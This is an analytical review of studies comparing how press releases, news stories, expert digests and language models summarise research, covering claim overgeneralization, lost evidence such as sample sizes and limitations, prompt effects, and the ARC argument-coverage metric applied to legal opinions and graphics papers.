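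Some of the exaggeration starts even earlier, in the abstract. Yavchitz, Boutron and colleagues (2012), in *Misrepresentation of Randomized Controlled Trials in Press Releases and News Coverage*, studied press releases about 70 trials. They found spin in 93% of the releases when the abstract's conclusion had spin, compared with 17% when it had none. Assessors who read the full articles judged the treatment beneficial in 54% of the trials and neutral in 26%, while assessors who read only the press releases judged it beneficial in 79% and neutral in 3%. These assessors were looking closely for problems, so ordinary readers might be misled more often.

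### What reaches the news

*Media reporting on research presented at scientific meetings* (Woloshin and Schwartz, 2006) examined 187 news stories about research presented at five large medical conferences. Of these stories, 34% did not give the size of the study, and 40% did not put the main result in numbers. Only one of the 17 stories about animal studies included a warning that the results might not apply to people, and only five of the 24 stories about studies with fewer than 30 participants included a caution that small studies are imprecise.

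Most of this research was unpublished, but only two of 175 stories noted that it was unpublished, might not have been peer reviewed or might change. One of the two was about an HIV vaccine that turned out not to prevent infection. The story reported that the company would check for this in three years.

Winters, Larsson and colleagues (2019) provide the clearest comparison between claims and evidence in *The association between quality measures of medical university press releases*. They recorded which items were reported correctly in 170 press releases from medical universities in five countries and in 496 resulting news stories. The last two columns show how often the news included an item when the release had it and when it didn't, averaged over the releases.

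| Item | In press releases | In news stories | In news, if in the release | In news, if not in the release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main results | 100% | 98% | 98% | No such releases |
| Main conclusions | 92% | 96% | 95% | 78% |
| Number of participants | 64% | 62% | 75% | 35% |
| Results in numbers | 60% | 55% | 82% | 6% |
| Control group | 65% | 36% | 53% | 9% |
| Important limitations | 21% | 21% | 48% | 11% |
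| Source of funding | 59% | 7% | 9% | 5% |

Almost every story reported the conclusion, but only about half gave the numbers and about a third mentioned the control group. This fits the data prediction. The comparison is a little unfair, because a story about a study will almost always report what it found, and some studies may not have had a control group. The coders also agreed only moderately well. But nothing about how the stories were selected forced journalists to leave out the numbers, and the gap of about 40 percentage points is too large to be explained by careless coding.

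The last two columns suggest where the evidence disappears. When a press release included numbers, 82% of the news stories did too, compared with 6% when it didn't. Most journalists apparently kept the numbers they received and seldom checked the paper for missing ones. Most releases also named the funding source, but journalists dropped it. *Disclosure of study funding and author conflicts of interest in press releases* (Sumner, Schwartz and colleagues, 2021) found the same steep loss in a larger sample from 2011, where 94% of papers, 29% of press releases and 9% of news stories named a funder. Knowing who paid for a study helps readers decide how far to trust its evidence, though it isn't evidence for the study's claim.

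More recent news looks similar. Heston (2024), in *Critical Gaps in Medical Research Reporting by Online News Media*, compared 50 news reports with the trials they covered, all from 2023 and 2024. The conclusions matched in 86% of cases, but only 38% of the reports gave statistics such as confidence intervals, and 28% mentioned limitations. In all seven mismatches, the news report overstated the finding. One headline said that a supplement reduced heart problems, when the trial had concluded that it "might". Another report applied a result for one age group to everyone. The sample is small, but if the mistakes were random, some of the seven should have understated the finding.

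*Quality of information in news media reports*, a 2022 review by Oxman, Larun and colleagues, estimates that 97% of news reports about treatments mention at least one benefit, but only 40% cover possible harms, and 53% give the size of the effect. These are rough averages, because results varied widely among the studies it combined.

University press offices and newspapers compete for attention, which gives them a reason to cut caveats. A language model may not have that reason, so digests that doctors write for other doctors, such as NEJM Journal Watch, would be a closer human comparison for AI summaries.

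### How strongly a model thinks an abstract states its claim

Paywalls and copyright can limit a language model to a study's abstract. *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?* (Thelwall, 2026) tested whether relying on abstracts could make findings look more certain than they are.

He downloaded up to 5,000 articles from each of eight journals published by MDPI, covering agronomy, electronics, fractals, healthcare, the humanities, chemistry, social science and sustainability. He gave the full text of each article, without its references, to OpenAI's model GPT-OSS 120B. He asked the model to identify the main result and rate how strongly the author claimed it in the abstract, the discussion and the conclusion, from 1 (very weak) to 10 (very strong). Many articles lacked one of these sections or a complete set of scores, which left about 14,000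 of the original 34,000. The number left per journal ranged from 193 in the humanities journal to 2,955 in *Healthcare*.

In six of the eight journals, the model rated the discussion the most cautious section. The strongest claims were sometimes in the conclusion and sometimes in the abstract, as in *Healthcare* and the chemistry journal *Molecules*. Most differences were statistically significant. In the humanities and social science journals, the three sections scored about the same. When Thelwall asked the model to rate whole articles in a separate test, it gave the humanities and social sciences the lowest scores, so authors in those fields may be cautious throughout.

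Thelwall used one model and articles from one publisher, and nobody compared the model's ratings with human ones. He argues that a human check was unnecessary because he wanted to know how a model would interpret the text, not how a person would. That is reasonable for his purpose, but it means the results can't establish that researchers hedged less in their abstracts. Boutron's human readers provide some support, since they also found less spin in discussions than in the conclusions of either the paper or the abstract, although they studied only medical trials with disappointing results. The differences Thelwall found may also be small, because with more than a thousand articles from each of the six journals, even a small gap could be statistically significant.

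A more important limitation is that the model was given the whole article when it rated the abstract, and it never wrote a summary. Thelwall's results suggest that a model working from an abstract could write an overconfident summary, but testing this would require giving the model the abstract alone and comparing its summary with one written from the full paper.

### Evidence the model never saw

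Even a model that summarised abstracts perfectly would reproduce their omissions. Suppose the paper with 10 claims and 40 evidence units has an abstract that keeps five of the claims and eight of the units, and a model's summary of the abstract keeps four claims and six units. Compared with the abstract, the summary has lost 20% of the claims and 25% of the evidence, which is almost proportionate. Compared with the paper, it has kept 40% of the claims but only 15% of the evidence. Most of the missing material was already absent from the abstract.

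If an abstract makes a disappointing trial sound encouraging, an accurate summary of the abstract will too, and it will pass any faithfulness check that uses the abstract as the source. A more cautious prompt can't restore a sample size or a side effect that the model never received. The model might supply the missing fact from its training data or by guessing, but a reader couldn't easily tell which.

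A model with access to the full paper could look up what the abstract lacks, which the journalists in Winters's study rarely did. A model that reads only search excerpts may have even less information than the abstract provides. In either case, the model could at least state which version of the paper it summarized, much as Frazer pointed readers to the full edition in his preface.

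## Models and people summarising the same research

Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, tested whether language models make findings sound broader than they are, using summaries from NEJM Journal Watch, a digest for doctors, as the human comparison. They collected 4,900 summaries from ten models, including versions of ChatGPT, Claude, LLaMA and DeepSeek. Of these, 4,300 summarised abstracts and 600 full articles. Half of the 200 abstracts came from leading medical journals and half from journals such as *Nature* and *Science*. The 100 articles all reported clinical studies that Journal Watch had covered.

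### Three ways to broaden a claim

Two coders marked a text as "generalized" if any of its result claims was a generic, a present-tense claim or a recommendation. A generic describes a whole category of people or things without saying how many, as in "parental warmth is protective". A present-tense claim such as "the drug reduces pain" applies beyond the people in the study, unlike "the drug reduced pain". A recommendation turns a finding into advice, such as saying that doctors should offer a therapy that helped patients in a trial.

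The coders compared each summary with its source and did not ask whether the source claimed too much. The invented nap paper opens with "A short afternoon nap improves older adults' memory for word lists", which is already generic and in the present tense. The coders would not count a model as overgeneralizing if it repeated that sentence.

Of the 100 medical abstracts, 20 contained a generalized conclusion. When ChatGPT-4o summarised the same abstracts after a plain request, 65 of its summaries did, a rise of 45 percentage points. It introduced a generalization in 48 summaries whose abstracts had none and removed the generalization from 3 others. It had more chances to broaden than to narrow, because 80 of the abstracts started out restricted. But it broadened 60% of those 80 and narrowed only 15% of the other 20, so the changes clearly lean toward broadening, which is consistent with the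 strength prediction.

The older models rarely added recommendations, arguably the riskiest change. With the plain request, each of the four did so in three to six of its 200 summaries. They changed a quantified claim to a generic one much more often, in 13 to 53 summaries per model.

In one example, the abstract reported that weekly doses of 0.75 or 1.5 mg of the diabetes drug dulaglutide improved young patients' blood sugar control more than a placebo did over 26 weeks, with no effect on body mass index. LLaMA 3.3 called the drug "an effective and safe treatment option" for improving blood sugar control in young people with type 2 diabetes, in a sentence that omitted the doses, the placebo and the 26-week period.

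Broad claims and missing data can occur together, but the coders counted only the broad claims. They would count a summary as generalized if it included the claim "dulaglutide improves blood sugar control", even if it also gave every figure from the trial. They would not count a summary that gave no figures if it claimed only that "the drug did better than a placebo in this trial". The study is therefore good evidence on the prediction about claim strength, but only indirect evidence on the one about missing data.

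### Differences between models

Across all ten models, the odds of containing a generalized conclusion were about twice as high for summaries as for the original abstracts, but the models differed widely. The table shows how many of each model's summaries of the 100 medical abstracts contained a generalized conclusion, first with a plain request and then with an instruction not to introduce inaccuracies.

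| Text | Plain request | Accuracy instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Original abstracts | 20 | – |
| Claude 2 | 19 | Not tested |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31 | 24 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 34 | 46 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 40 | Not tested |
| ChatGPT-4.5 | 41 | Not tested |
| DeepSeek | 46 | 87 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50 | 56 |
| LLaMA 2 70B | 51 | Not tested |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65 | 80 |
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 89 | 93 |

None of the Claude models differed significantly from the abstracts in how often they generalized, and Peters and Chin-Yee recommend Claude for summarising science. The case is strong for Claude 2 but weaker for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which produced 40 generalized summaries, twice the abstracts' total. Peters and Chin-Yee list ChatGPT-4.5 among the models that overgeneralized, although it produced only one more generalized summary than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Neither model's result met the stricter threshold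 they had set to account for multiple tests.

Asking for accuracy nearly doubled the overall odds of a generalized conclusion, and DeepSeek's count rose from 46 to 87. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the exception. Peters and Chin-Yee suggest that the instruction may have worked like telling a person not to think of a pink elephant, but they did not test this. Only one of their three prompts asked for accuracy, so its specific wording may have caused the increase. Rollwage, an outside commentator, similarly said in Live Science's *AI chatbots oversimplify scientific studies and gloss over critical details* that more work on the prompts might have improved or clarified the results.

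The odds of a generalized conclusion were also 76% lower at a temperature of 0 than at 0.7. Temperature controls how much randomness goes into the choice of each token, and at 0 a model almost always picks the most probable one. People who use a chatbot's ordinary website usually can't change this setting.

### Models against doctors' digests

Peters and Chin-Yee compared summaries by GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek with those in Journal Watch. The odds of a summary containing a generalized conclusion were 4.85 times as high for the three models combined as for Journal Watch.

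This means that the odds were almost five times as high, not that the summaries contained a generalized conclusion almost five times as often. In the ChatGPT-4o example, the odds were 65 to 35 for the summaries and 20 to 80 for the abstracts, an odds ratio of about 7.4, but the summaries contained a generalized conclusion only 3.25 times as often. When an outcome is common, an odds ratio always looks more dramatic than the ratio of percentages.

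The figure of 4.85 also combines very different models. When Peters and Chin-Yee ran GPT-4 Turbo outside the ChatGPT website, its odds of overgeneralising were about twice those of Journal Watch, while DeepSeek's were about 29 times as high. Four of the six sets of 100 summaries came from GPT-4 Turbo, which was already old when the study came out. The comparison with human experts did not include the Claude models, which had stayed closest to the abstracts.

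The odds of a generalized conclusion were about a third higher in the experts' summaries than in the articles, but the difference was not statistically significant. With only 100 articles, the true odds for the experts could be slightly lower than the articles' odds or more than double them. The experts were also specialists writing for specialists, so a comparison with the university press officers in Sumner's study might have been more favorable to the models.

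### What a summary is for

Grawitch argues in *AI Overgeneralizes Science* that whether a broader claim is a mistake depends on what readers want from a summary. Peters and Chin-Yee mostly compare summaries with abstracts, which he considers deliberately cautious. Authors use the discussion section to explain what their results might mean, and he thinks readers expect a summary to include some of that explanation. He also objects that their study can't distinguish exaggeration from an inference that most scientists would accept.

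Peters and Chin-Yee did not judge whether any generalization was justified, and they accept that many are useful. Their percentages measure how often models broadened a claim, whether or not the broader claim was correct.

Discussions tended to be more cautious than abstracts in both Thelwall's and Boutron's studies, which makes it harder to defend the idea that abstracts are the cautious part of a paper. If the abstract's restraint explained the gap, the gap should also have been smaller when the models summarised whole articles. But ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek, which summarised both, each had a higher odds ratio for articles than for abstracts. Journal Watch writers also have to make studies intelligible to busy readers, and they did so without significantly broadening the claims.

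In *The 42 problem in AI-assisted research*, Spitale and Germani (2026) suggest the more useful standard of whether readers can recover the context that a summary removes. By that standard, a model could reasonably write that dulaglutide did better than a placebo over 26 weeks and may therefore be useful in practice, because a reader could see both the finding and the inference. "Dulaglutide is effective and safe" gives only the inference, and the reader can't tell whether it came from the authors or the model.

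Grawitch also tried the study's three prompts on the Peters and Chin-Yee article itself, using ChatGPT 5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the same kinds of generalization did not reliably appear. He calls the test anecdotal, and one article can't show much, but the result raises the question of whether newer models still have the problem.

### Do newer models still do it?

Nobody appears to have repeated the full study on models released in 2026. Belem, Wu and colleagues came closest in *From 'May' to 'Is'* (2026). They gave five models 397 single-sentence scientific findings and asked for a paraphrase and a version in the style of *The New York Times*. Another model then judged whether the original or the new sentence sounded more certain. Certainty changed in 38% to 64% of the paraphrases, depending on the model, and in 44% to 75% of the news versions. Across these and similar tasks with radiology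 reports, most models were 1.5 to 2 times as likely to raise certainty as to lower it.

LLaMA 3.3, the only model in both studies, again did badly, making the most changes in its paraphrases. A Claude 4.5 model changed the certainty of 75% of the findings it rewrote as news, so the good record of earlier Claude models may not extend to every version or task. Some of the changes came from imitating journalists, who often use phrases such as "scientists have discovered".

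Lowering the temperature is not a dependable remedy either. Peters and Chin-Yee found fewer generalized conclusions at temperature 0. Belem and colleagues later found that always choosing the most probable token, which is roughly what temperature 0 does, made models distort the certainty of claims more often, mainly by overstating it. The two studies used different models and measured different things, so both results could be correct. Prompts designed to preserve certainty reduced the distortion but did not eliminate it.

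These results are limited because the study tested mostly lightweight models and had them reword sentences rather than summarise papers. People also disagreed a lot about which of two sentences sounded more certain, although the judging model matched their average verdict better than a typical individual did. No humans rewrote the same findings, so the study can't show whether models inflate certainty more than people do.

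In *Summarization is Not Dead Yet*, Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues (2026) compared people with stronger models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on sources ranging from science to European legal texts. Raters who did not know who had written each summary ranked the human one above a given model's in 66% to 90% of cases. On five-point scales, the human summaries scored 0.17 to 0.51 points higher for informativeness and faithfulness, while GPT and Claude scored higher for coherence. The human summaries were also shorter relative to their sources, so greater length does not explain their higher ratings. But the informativeness ratings don't show whether the models dropped claims or the evidence for them.

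*Enhancing the quality and trustworthiness of large language model-generated summaries* seems to contradict this, reporting faithfulness scores of 89% for model-written summaries of cancer research and 62% for plain-language summaries by experts. However, the two groups of summaries came from different collections of papers. People also tend to add background that is true but absent from the source, which lowers their scores. Liu and colleagues saw this in their science-news summaries, where the human versions scored below the models' average when checkers used only the source, but recovered when checkers could consult outside information.

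Other comparisons found smaller differences. In *No significant differences between large language model prompting strategies and human experts*, GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 did about as well as experts at condensing a consensus on knee rehabilitation into 300 words. The shared word limit makes the comparison fair, but the study tested one set of recommendations, not a range of research papers.

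Lyu and Ke (2025), in *Not too long do read*, used a much larger collection of 35,626 very short summaries that researchers had written for annotated reference lists. They asked five freely downloadable models to summarise the same papers from their abstracts. The models stuck more closely to the abstracts' wording, with 33% to 40% of their words not appearing there, compared with 46% of the researchers' words, although the researchers may have read the full papers. Like the researchers, the models drew mostly on sentences about results. Reusing the authors' words should help to preserve the strength of a claim, but a summary can still overstate it by changing "reduced" to "reduces" or dropping "may".

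### When the model reports more than people do

Some comparisons favour the models. *Using Large Language Models to Summarize Evidence in Biomedical Articles* (Colder Carras, Qureshi and colleagues, 2026) compared ChatGPT with people at writing annotated bibliographies, which list sources with a short note on each. Ideally, each note covers the quality of the study and how it fits with other research. Three versions of ChatGPT wrote 45 notes, and two people, a professor and a recent master's graduate, wrote 30, all on the same 15 papers. Two assessors scored every note.

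| Result | ChatGPT | People |
|---|---|---|
| Discusses both quality and context, first assessor | 73% | 27% |
| Discusses both quality and context, second assessor | 80% | 10% |
| No errors, first assessor | 64% | 83% |
| No errors, second assessor | 36% | 73% |

Both groups captured the main points about equally well. ChatGPT was far more likely to include something about the study's quality, the opposite of what an editor like Strauss would have wanted. But it made more mistakes, and the assessors counted a discussion of quality and context as present even if it was wrong. In six of its 15 notes, ChatGPT-5 warned of "selection bias" when the correct term was publication bias. In another, it described a paper on human papillomavirus instead of the one on jaw disorders.

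A general warning about a type of study can also come from a model's training instead of the paper, so it doesn't show that the model kept the paper's own evidence. ChatGPT's notes averaged 113 words to the humans' 90, which gave it slightly more room. The assessors also weren't fully blind to who wrote each note. One had produced the ChatGPT-5 notes himself, and the other correctly guessed the source of more than 90% of the notes.

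*ChatGPT‐4o Compared With Human Researchers in Writing Plain‐Language Summaries for Cochrane Reviews* (Ágústsdóttir, Rosenberg and Baker, 2025) is a randomised trial that deals more directly with evidence. Cochrane publishes reviews that combine the research on a medical question, each with a summary for the public. For 18 reviews, the trial compared the published human summary with one that ChatGPT-4o wrote from the abstract. Two members of a Cochrane editorial group scored all 36 summaries without knowing who had written them.

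Assessors judged that ChatGPT-4o had summarised the results sufficiently in 94% of assessments, compared with 61% for the human authors, who had written or helped to write the reviews. For the limitations of the evidence, the figures were 64% and 36%.

This is the same model that broadened many claims in Peters and Chin-Yee's study. The biggest difference was probably the prompt. Ágústsdóttir and colleagues based theirs on Cochrane's guidance and revised it after early versions led ChatGPT to invent, omit or alter material. The assessors' checklist came from the same guidance, so the prompt in effect included the marking criteria. The human authors had access to the guidance too, but apparently didn't follow it as closely. The two assessors were also co-authors of the trial, and their checklist covered whether a summary described the limitations sufficiently, but not whether it described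 them correctly.

### What goes missing unless someone asks for it

Zorcic, Bartsch and colleagues (2026), in *Trial Files*, directly measured the effect of the prompt. They run a newsletter that uses OpenAI models to summarise clinical trials for doctors. For 96 trial abstracts, they compared the prompt "Summarize this abstract" with a longer one that listed what to include. The table gives the percentage of summaries that reported each item correctly.

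| Item | Plain request | Itemised prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Patient population | 91.7% | 97.9% |
| Primary outcome | 84.4% | 92.7% |
| Comparison groups | 75.8% | 94.7% |
| Blinding | 59.7% | 92.2% |
| Study phase | 54.5% | 97.1% |
| Sample size | 44.8% | 85.4% |

With the plain request, the model's summaries usually described who was in the trial and what it measured. They were much less reliable on the trial's size and on blinding (whether patients or researchers knew who was getting which treatment), details that help readers decide how far to trust the result. This fits the data prediction, but the researchers did not score the main finding, so claims and evidence can't be compared directly. They also counted missing and incorrect items together and used a single reviewer.

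The study included no human summaries, but 62% of the news stories that Winters and her co-authors examined gave the correct number of participants. Journalists therefore seem to have done better than the model given a plain request and worse than the model given a list. The comparison is rough, since the journalists covered different studies and often worked from press releases that lacked the number.

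The summaries came from models that are now several years old. Zorcic and colleagues later checked 30 newer summaries and found very few invented details. But they marked an item as "not applicable" if the summary left it out, so the check can't show whether newer models omit less.

Few of these comparisons examine references, because digests and summaries of abstracts don't normally include them. Rubinstein, Mohsin and colleagues (2025) did examine them in *Summarizing clinical evidence utilizing large language models for cancer treatments*. They asked four models to describe how six treatments for two blood disorders had developed, with citations from the literature. Two specialists found that the citations were often wrong or missing, and that some of the cited studies did not exist. The models were given no papers, so this was mostly a test of memory, and there were no human-written versions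 to compare.

The specialists found no invented material in the synopses by Claude 3.5, the best of the four models, but those synopses often played down or left out evidence that the treatments were toxic. Oxman's review found the same weakness in news reports on treatments. A synopsis that omits side effects could be dangerous if a doctor used it to choose a cancer drug, even if it contained no false statements.

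Full papers are a harder test. In *Artificial intelligence can match domain experts in evidence extraction and critical appraisal* (2026), experts and four models answered detailed questions about 24 papers. The papers examined whether a virus related to one that causes tumours in mice might cause breast cancer in people. The models were GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and a smaller version of each. Researchers compared 75 of each model's written answers with the combined answers of three experts.

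In 67 of the 75 answers, GPT-5 left out something that an expert had mentioned, but in 62 it added correct information from the paper that none of the experts had included. The standard was everything that three experts had noticed between them, so any one expert would probably have missed a lot too. Most of the models' omissions were minor. The more serious ones were concentrated in answers to questions about methods and limitations, where the models often didn't discuss the sample size, the country of the study or possible errors in the paper. The experts also agreed with one another least on those questions.

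The two Gemini models judged the papers' evidence more leniently than the experts did. One paper compared changes in mouse populations with rates of breast cancer, which is weak evidence that a virus causes the disease. The Gemini models gave this paper scores of 8 and 10 on the researchers' list of ten criteria for causation. GPT-5 applied the criteria about as strictly as the experts did.

A human evaluator also found 13 contradictions within the papers. Given the full papers, GPT-5 found only one of these, along with five that the evaluator had missed. When the researchers showed it only the relevant passages, it found 12 of the 13. A short passage makes the task easier partly because it tells the model where to look, but the result shows that GPT-5 could usually understand the evidence it had overlooked. A reader who suspects that a summary omits a weakness may therefore learn more by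 giving the model the methods section or a single table than by asking it to summarise the whole paper again.

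## Which parts of an argument survive in a model's summary

Testing the data prediction requires separating a source's claims from its evidence and checking how much of each reaches the summary. None of the comparisons between models and people did this. The closest method is ARC (Argument Representation Coverage), which produced the finding that eight models left out a third to a half of the important facts in computer graphics papers. Elaraby and Litman also used it on legal opinions and compared how well different parts of an argument survived.

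### How ARC scores a summary

ARC needs documents in which people have already labelled the arguments. One collection is 1,049 Canadian legal opinions, which average about 4,400 words. Their labels are issue (a question before the court), conclusion (the ruling) and reason (why the court ruled that way). The other is the 40 graphics papers, which average about 6,500 words. Their labels, from Lauscher and colleagues, are own claim (about the paper's own work), background claim (about earlier research or the field in general) and data (results or citations that support a claim).

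Only important arguments count towards the score. For the legal opinions, these are the arguments an expert included in a reference summary. For the graphics papers, annotators had rated each sentence's relevance to a summary from 1 to 5, and Elaraby and Litman used only sentences that were rated 5 and contained a labelled argument.

GPT-4o then breaks each argument into atomic facts, statements that each contain a single piece of information. It sometimes gets them wrong. In one opinion, a father had asked the court to cite his children's mother for contempt because she had denied access. GPT-4o correctly listed the contempt application but also listed an application for denial of access, which nobody had made. An automatic check compares each fact with the original argument and removes mistakes like this.

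Finally, an LLM judge reads the summary and marks each fact as covered, missing or wrong. A covered fact scores 1, and a missing or wrong one scores 0. If F is the set of facts in an argument r, and δ(f, S) is the score of fact f in summary S, the coverage of that argument is

ARC_role(r, S) = (1 / |F|) × Σ δ(f, S), summed over every fact f in F

The score for the whole summary is the average over R, the set of important arguments in the document:

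ARC_score(S) = (1 / |R|) × Σ ARC_role(r, S), summed over every argument r in R

*Improving Argument Saliency Coverage in Small LLMs for Long Legal Opinion Summarization* (Elaraby, Elhady and Litman, 2026) gives a worked example from a custody case. A very small model (0.6 billion parameters) summarised the opinion in 302 words.

| Argument | Facts | Covered | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Issue: who should have custody of the two youngest children | 3 | 0 | 0 |
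| Conclusion: the mother gets custody and primary care | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Reason: she had been their main caretaker and seemed closer to them | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Reason: the father was retired and might have more time, but other factors outweighed this | 3 | 0 | 0 |

The summary scores (0 + 1 + 0 + 0) / 4 = 0.25. It gives the ruling but none of the court's reasons, as the data prediction implies. After training on summaries by a larger model, the same small model covered the ruling and seven of the eight facts in the reasons.

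The judge was strict in giving the 302-word summary no credit for this issue. The summary mentioned that the parents could not agree on custody, but apparently got no credit because it didn't specify the two youngest children. An LLM judge can also be too lenient when it assesses a summary as a whole. *TriBench-Ko* (2026), a test of models on Korean court work, describes a summary that correctly stated why a contract was void but omitted the courts' reasoning. Qwen3.5-9B, acting as the judge, accepted the summary, but the expert annotation marks the missing reasoning as a serious loss.

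A judge should be less likely to overlook a gap when asked about one fact at a time, although Karkehabadi and colleagues found that even their best text-only check detected omitted facts only modestly better than chance. Elaraby and Litman compared ARC with two legal experts' ratings of 87 summaries. The correlation was 0.59 with GPT-4o as the judge and 0.64 with a DeepSeek model, where 1 would be perfect. ARC agreed with the experts more closely than the other automatic measures they tried, but Elaraby and Litman had no expert ratings for the graphics papers.

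### Omissions and errors

The eight small models, from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families, were simply asked to summarise each document in a set number of words. That number matched the length of the human summary for a legal opinion and the longest human summary for a graphics paper. The table shows the results with the DeepSeek model as judge.

| Measure | Legal opinions | Graphics papers |
|---|---|---|
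| Coverage, human summaries | 0.98 | 0.81 |
| Coverage, best model | 0.73 | 0.81 |
| Coverage, weakest model | 0.54 | 0.63 |
| Important facts missing, by model | 28% to 47% | 35% to 50% |
| Important facts wrong, by model | 3% to 6% | 0.5% to 1.3% |

The models omitted eight to eleven times as many facts as they got wrong in the legal opinions, and more than thirty times as many in the graphics papers. Even so, the error counts may be too high. One paper claimed that its method had a useful property that an earlier, cited method lacked. A model's summary mentioned the property but not the earlier method, and GPT-4o marked the fact as wrong because leaving out the comparison was misleading. "Missing" seems a better label, since the summary didn't contradict the paper.

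The gap between human and model summaries of the legal opinions is smaller than it looks. The human summaries score almost 1 partly because they help to define which arguments are important. A second expert summarising the same opinion would probably choose slightly different arguments and score lower. For the graphics papers, importance came from separate ratings, and the human summaries left out almost a fifth of the important content. The best model, Qwen-2.5-7B, did about as well. It scored slightly lower when GPT-4o was the judge (0.80 against 0.84), and its word limit was longer than most of the human summaries.

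The legal opinions were probably harder because arguments make up about 8% of their text but two thirds of the human summaries. A model has to find a few important sentences among thousands of words of procedure and background. In the graphics papers, sentences containing arguments make up 74% of the text, so they are easy to find.

Qwen-2.5-7B's coverage score on the papers averaged 0.81, even though the judge found only 64% of the individual facts. The two figures differ because the score gives every argument equal weight, however many facts it contains. Suppose a summary covers the only fact in one sentence and one of the four facts in another. Its coverage is (1 + 0.25) / 2 = 0.63, but it keeps only two of the five facts. The models may therefore have done worst on the sentences with the most facts, although the same gap could appear if they did worse on papers with a larger number of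 important sentences.

Coverage also doesn't show how much unimportant material a summary contains. On 100 of the legal opinions, Qwen-2.5-14B and Qwen-2.5-7B each covered about 64% of the important facts, but important facts made up 88% of the larger model's summaries and only 63% of the smaller model's.

### Which roles do models favour?

Elaraby and Litman use a bias score to compare roles. If C is the average coverage of a role and p is its share of all the arguments in the document, the score is

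β = (1 − C) / log(1 + p)

A role with perfect coverage scores 0, and higher scores mean worse treatment. Dividing by log(1 + p) makes rare roles look neglected. The division is meant to stop common roles from distorting the comparison, but coverage is already a proportion, so common roles have no built-in advantage to correct. With natural logarithms and coverage of 0.7, a role that makes up 10% of the arguments scores 0.3 / 0.095, or about 3.1, while one that makes up 60% scores 0.3 / 0.47, or about 0.64. The rare role would need coverage of about 0.94 to get the same score as the common one.

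This matters for the graphics papers, in which Lauscher and colleagues labelled 5,445 own claims, 4,093 pieces of data and 2,751 background claims. If a model covered 70% of each, the bias scores would be roughly 0.82 for own claims, 1.04 for data and 1.48 for background claims. Background claims would look the most neglected despite equal coverage.

Elaraby and Litman found that background claims had the worst bias scores in the graphics papers. When they removed the denominator and compared coverage directly, they concluded that frequency explained part of the difference. Models may still cover background claims less well, but the bias score exaggerates the gap. Data did not have the worst scores, which counts against the prediction about data.

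The legal result is different and more robust. Models covered conclusions better than issues or reasons, with or without the adjustment for frequency. This was still true when Elaraby and Litman compared arguments of similar length.

The models covered conclusions best even in opinions where at least 80% of the arguments fell in the first or last fifth. Elaraby and Litman checked these opinions because position could have favoured conclusions. The models drew most heavily on the beginning and end of each document, and conclusions mostly come near the end of an opinion, while issues tend to come near the start. Appearing late was not generally an advantage, since summaries tended to score lower the later the important arguments came in an opinion, with correlations between −0.09 and −0.37. In the graphics papers, the correlations were mostly too weak to distinguish from zero.

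The legal opinions therefore support the idea that models keep the conclusion and lose the support for it. But the models also covered issues, which are questions rather than evidence, less well than conclusions, so they may simply retain outcomes better than everything that leads up to them. A legal reason also differs somewhat from scientific data, since it can be a general principle that justifies the ruling, which Toulmin would call a warrant.

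Omitted background claims are harder to interpret. A 200-word summary can reasonably leave out what earlier researchers found, and readers who want to know what is new may not miss it. But authors discuss other people's work in background claims, so dropping them probably removes many references too. According to the University of Mannheim's annotation guidelines, background claims can also be hard to recognise, and a very conservative annotator might not label them at all.

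Neither collection measures references separately. The closest legal equivalents are the statutes and earlier cases that a court relies on. *Augmented Question-guided Retrieval (AQgR) of Indian Case Law* (2025) tested structured summaries of Indian judgments written by a language model. In most categories, nearly 90% of what the model extracted was correct, but it missed many of the statutes, precedents and facts. According to the paper, the model picked only the relevant statutes. This fits the prediction that summaries drop references, though dropping an irrelevant statute does little harm.

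### How equal coverage can hide lost evidence

The graphics papers are a weaker test of the data prediction than they seem, because their labels can apply to as little as a citation, while ARC uses whole sentences. For example, "Our method is faster than earlier ones [12]" contains both an own claim and data (the citation). A summary could keep the claim, drop the citation, and still get most of the credit for a sentence labelled as data.

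The restriction to important sentences is a bigger problem. Suppose a paper has 10 claims and 40 evidence units, and annotators give the top rating to six of each. If a model's summary covers four of the top-rated claims, four of the top-rated evidence units and nothing else, its ARC coverage would be 67% for both. But the summary would have kept 40% of the paper's claims and only 10% of its evidence.

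This is likely to matter in practice, because a paper's own claims were the most common kind of argument among the sentences that annotators rated most relevant. The annotators may have been right that a short summary needs the claims most. But if they share the editors' habit of valuing conclusions over support, a test based on their ratings won't penalize a model for dropping the same evidence.

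ARC can show whether a model keeps the support that people consider essential, but not whether it loses evidence at a higher rate than claims across the whole paper, which is the data prediction. Someone could test that prediction by scoring every labelled argument in the 40 papers, including those with low ratings, and treating the claim and the data in each sentence separately.

### Asking for the arguments

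The plain request didn't indicate that arguments mattered, so Elaraby and Litman tried a second prompt that told four of the models to focus mainly on the key arguments. The second prompt mostly failed to help. All four models scored lower on the graphics papers, including Qwen-2.5-7B, which fell from 0.80 to 0.75. On the legal opinions, two models improved and two got worse, and the largest gain was from 0.68 to 0.70.

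In the 2026 follow-up, Elaraby and colleagues got better results with a more specific prompt, which defined issues, reasoning and conclusions and told the model to list all three for every argument before writing the summary. Coverage of the legal opinions rose for all four sizes of Qwen3 they tested, from 0.41 to 0.58 for the smallest and from 0.66 to 0.70 for the largest.

The itemised prompt in the Trial Files study helped in a similar way. An instruction to focus on "key arguments" doesn't specify which parts are key, so the model may include only the conclusion. A list of the parts to include leaves less open to interpretation. The legal prompt also had the model write a plan first, so it isn't clear how much of the improvement came from the definitions and how much from the planning.

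### Newer and larger models

The follow-up also tested newer models on the same legal opinions. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini scored 0.74, almost the same as the freely available Qwen3-14B. Both did better than the untrained 8-billion-parameter Qwen3, which scored 0.66, but still missed or misstated about a quarter of the important content. GPT-5-mini is a smaller version of a 2025 model, so the strongest current systems may do better.

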